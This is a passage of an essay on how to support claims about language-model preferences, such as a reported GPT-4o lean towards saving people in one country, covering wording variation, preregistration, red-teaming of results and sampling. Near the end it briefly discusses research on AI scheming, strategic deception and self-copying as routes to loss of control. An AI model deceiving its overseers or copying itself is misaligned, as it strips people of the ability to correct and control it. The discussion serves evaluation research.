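To support the 64% claim, a study needs to report only the exact prompt, the model version, the settings, the number of answers and the number of refusals. Most careful studies can support a claim like this. The claim is not very interesting, but the charity would need to know it if it used the same prompt.

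To claim a tendency across wordings, researchers need a varied set of questions, including some that spell out what happens to the people who are not saved. They also need a margin of error that includes variation between wordings as well as between repeats of the same wording. If X wins under 18 of 20 wordings, the claim is well supported. If the average is 64% but individual wordings range from 30% to 95%, the accurate claim is that the model's choice depends on the wording.

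A model that saves fewer people in country X over more people in country Y is doing more than breaking ties in favour of X. Researchers can test for this by keeping one person in X and raising the number in Y. A model that only breaks ties should switch to Y as soon as Y has two people, while a model that values one life in X as much as ten in Y should keep choosing X until the number in Y gets close to ten. This tests the preference more directly than calculating a ratio from a fitted curve. The test needs a control in which both groups live in the same country, because a model that doesn't reliably save two people over one there isn't responding to the numbers. The prompt should also rule out differences in need between the groups.

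The claim about advice, writing and actions needs evidence from tasks other than comparing lives. Researchers could have the model divide a relief budget, sort requests for help by urgency or summarise reports of two floods, each in a new conversation with only the country names changed. Even then, the claim would cover the model's default character, not every character a prompt can produce.

For GPT-4o, the published evidence easily supports claims like the 64% claim. It gives some support to the claim that the tendency holds across wordings, although the tendency weakened when a critic's prompt stated the outcome for both groups. The claim that GPT-4o would save a smaller group over a larger one rests mainly on the exchange rates fitted by Mazeika and colleagues, which moved closer to one when models reasoned first. Khan and colleagues compared only equal numbers of people, so their result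 doesn't settle whether that claim is true. Neither team measured how GPT-4o treats nationalities in ordinary tasks, so the strongest version of the general claim is untested.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what researchers can and can't conclude for each kind of validity, along with suitable wording. It advises against writing that AI "causes improvement" in something without specifying the treatment, the quantity estimated and the period of the study. A claim about preferences should likewise name the model version, the kind of prompt and the answers the model could give.

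### What a wider claim needs

The table lists eight conditions for claims that go beyond the prompts tested, with a way to check each one for countries X and Y.

| Condition | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A stated population of prompts | Otherwise nobody can say which new prompts would count against the claim | Show outsiders some new prompts and see whether they agree on which ones belong |
| Varied wording and option order | A quirk of one prompt can look like a preference | Report the lean towards X for each wording and order, as well as the average |
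| A neutral option or a test of indifference | A forced answer may only break a tie | Add one more person in Y and see whether the model switches |
| More than one method | Each method distorts answers in its own way | Compare the pairwise choices with a direct ranking and a divided budget |
| Held-out issues and settings | A pattern may stop at the cases that revealed it | Predict the results for new tasks before running them |
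| A separate measure of conduct | A model may act differently from how it answers | Observe its work in new conversations that don't mention the earlier questions |
| Reported effect sizes and failures | A significant lean can be tiny, and discarded refusals can hide neutrality | Publish the rates, the refusals and the analyses that found nothing |
| Preregistration and attempts to overturn the result | Researchers who try many prompts can find almost any answer | Compare the paper with a dated plan, and let critics choose some of the prompts |

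A claim needs to meet only the conditions that match its scope. For example, the claim about a tendency across wordings doesn't require a measure of conduct, but the claim about advice and actions requires all eight conditions.

Using more than one method helps only if the methods could fail in different ways. Two forced-choice templates both lack a midpoint, so their agreement can't rule out that the model is indifferent. Kishore simulated AI ratings with a built-in bias towards longer texts. The combined ratings from three models and four prompts correlated at 0.88 with those of trained human raters, a good result by the usual standards, but neither that correlation nor the consistency of the ratings revealed the bias. It appeared only in a check of whether the gap between AI and human scores grew with length. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language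 Models* combined 15 choice tests because no single test could identify every preference in its model.

It also helps to check that a measure does not track something it shouldn't. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* had models rank the same entities alphabetically as well as by preference. The alphabetical rankings were almost perfect, so the models could do the task. Those rankings were also unrelated to the preference rankings, so the preferences weren't a by-product of alphabetical order. In the case of X and Y, researchers could ask the model to rank countries by poverty. If that ranking nearly matched its ranking of whom to save, the model might be judging need rather than worth.

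Predicting held-out choices is much easier than predicting behaviour in held-out settings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities correctly predicted at least 88.9% of held-out choices in all 28 combinations of model and subject. But those choices were the same kind as those used for fitting, and the utilities were of little use in the writing competition.

Researchers also need to set their thresholds before they see the results. In the donation study's reading test, one model's accuracy on one set of questions fell slightly as its preference for the entity rose, with a p-value of 0.044. This would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers had preregistered 0.025 because they were testing the hypothesis on two sets of questions. They reported the result as not significant on that set and significant on the other.

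### Preregistration and attempts to overturn a result

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan of the hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting data. Khan and colleagues recommend it for research on models' cultural values, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends it for AI evaluations in general. Preregistration is harder to enforce with language models than with people, because a researcher can privately run an experiment hundreds of times in an afternoon and then preregister the version that worked.

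Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers preregister an experiment and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance. To test the idea, they built two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, although they almost certainly were not. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days of a person's eating had fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time.

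The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. Whenever a combination produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released. It did not in 73.9% of cases in the review task and 72.7% in the calorie task. They also followed their own protocol by preregistering the experiment in March 2026. Seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20, the first eligible new model.

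Some of these failures may have been due to chance rather than the change of model. In the calorie task, a false effect meant that the model chose the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would do this about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such chance results would disappear when tested on another model that also guessed at random. The 72.7% figure is therefore weak evidence that prompts which manipulate one model don't work on the next. The protocol is useful either way, because it filters out chance results as well as manipulated ones.

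If GPT-4o's lean towards some countries disappeared in its successor, the original finding might have been false, or the developer might have changed the model. Waiting for the next model to test a finding therefore suits claims about language models in general better than claims about one model. To confirm a claim about a particular model, researchers can test the same model with new prompts.

Blandfort and Pawar took a similar approach in studying whether models can predict their own behaviour. They developed their methods on one part of the data. Before scoring any predictions on the rest, they wrote down the direction and acceptable size of each expected result, and what they would say if it failed. They then ran the final test once, and nine of the 13 results came out exactly as specified. They also published the four that didn't, which makes the other nine more believable.

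A preregistered result can still depend on a prompt that happened to suit it, so someone should also try to make it fail. Summerfield and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together, and Khan and colleagues suggest red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a result. For X and Y, the two sides could first agree on what counts as a fair rewording. A critic would then write 20 prompts intended to reverse the lean, and the paper would report how many did. Without that agreement, a critic could find apparent instability by trying hundreds of prompts, just as an enthusiast could find an apparent preference.

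### Holding sceptics to the same standard

Experiments that find instability are narrow too. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are limited and don't show cultural evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid". They are less careful when they conclude, after comparing GPT-4o's answers about 11 countries on two scales, that models' outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". One case is enough to show that removing the midpoint *can* turn apparent equality into a hierarchy, but not how often this happens with other questions or models.

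The claim that models have no stable preferences is also general, so testing it requires a population of prompts, equivalent wordings and a baseline. Summerfield and colleagues point out that perfect behaviour is the wrong baseline for detecting scheming, because random variation produces lapses without any bad intent. Random variation can also make a model's choices inconsistent when it has a stable preference, so a test for preferences shouldn't use perfect consistency as its baseline.

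Sceptics also have to test strong preferences, because the same disturbance can reverse a close choice but barely affect a lopsided one. Suppose a rewording lowers the log-odds of choosing the first option by 1. If the model chose that option 60% of the time before, it now chooses it 36% of the time, so its preference reverses. If it chose the option 99% of the time, the rate falls only to 97%. Researchers would therefore find many reversals if they tested only close pairs, and almost none if they tested only lopsided ones.

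Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model's reported preferences are "only well-defined in the context they were assessed in". This reasonably describes how their models ranked lives in different regions against each other. It is too strong for their whole list of outcomes, whose broad order hardly changed between contexts. A model that can't decide between saving a life in one region and saving a life in another may still reliably prefer saving either one to receiving a kayak.

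### When full coverage is impossible

Researchers can support a general claim without testing every wording, issue and task if they sample well. Suppose they draw 20 tasks at random from a record of what people ask a model to do, and the lean towards X appears in all 20. They can then be 95% confident that it appears in at least about 86% of the tasks in that record, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. This would justify saying that the model usually favours X, but the sample could still miss rare, important tasks such as military planning.

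The objection is stronger where no such record exists or where people keep inventing new uses. Researchers then have to choose the variations most likely to break the pattern and say which ones they left out. They can spread this work over several studies. Salaudeen and colleagues describe validation as a process that never ends, in which different groups can add evidence over time.

Safety is a harder case, because waiting for a well-supported general claim can be dangerous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy themselves. Three reviewers independently rated how well each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would generalise to real use. They rated no study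 highly on the last of these. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

These ratings involve a lot of judgement. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as leaning against models having it. Stricter scoring would have strengthened that verdict, and more generous scoring could have reversed it. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

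Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence of a possibly irreversible harm is "not grounds for inaction", and recommend investing in better tests instead of dismissing the risk or raising the alarm. They add that for the most dangerous abilities, realistic evidence may be impossible to collect responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a self-copying system onto the internet to find out whether it spreads, so a regulator who insisted on such evidence would not act in time.

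Summerfield and colleagues reject a related argument, that the stakes are high enough to justify counting any kind of data as evidence of scheming, because they think letting the importance of an outcome affect how people assess the evidence leads to groupthink and confirmation bias. Their position is compatible with acting early. If p is the probability of a harm, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of a precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C. A large L can therefore justify a precaution even when p is small, but it doesn't justify reporting a larger p.

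Suppose the charity reads that its model chose X in 64% of forced choices, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that this lean affects which appeals it features. By that estimate, the lean probably has no effect, but spending a day testing the charity's own prompt, removing country names from it, or letting the model report a tie would each be a small burden compared with money going to the wrong disaster. Retraining the model would be harder to justify on this evidence, since it might only teach the model to say "no preference" on questionnaires.

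Reassuring results from narrow experiments deserve more suspicion than worrying ones, because acting on reassurance usually means dropping a precaution. If the charity skipped its own test because GPT-4o chose the neutral option when the scale had one, it would be relying on an option that the charity's prompt doesn't offer.
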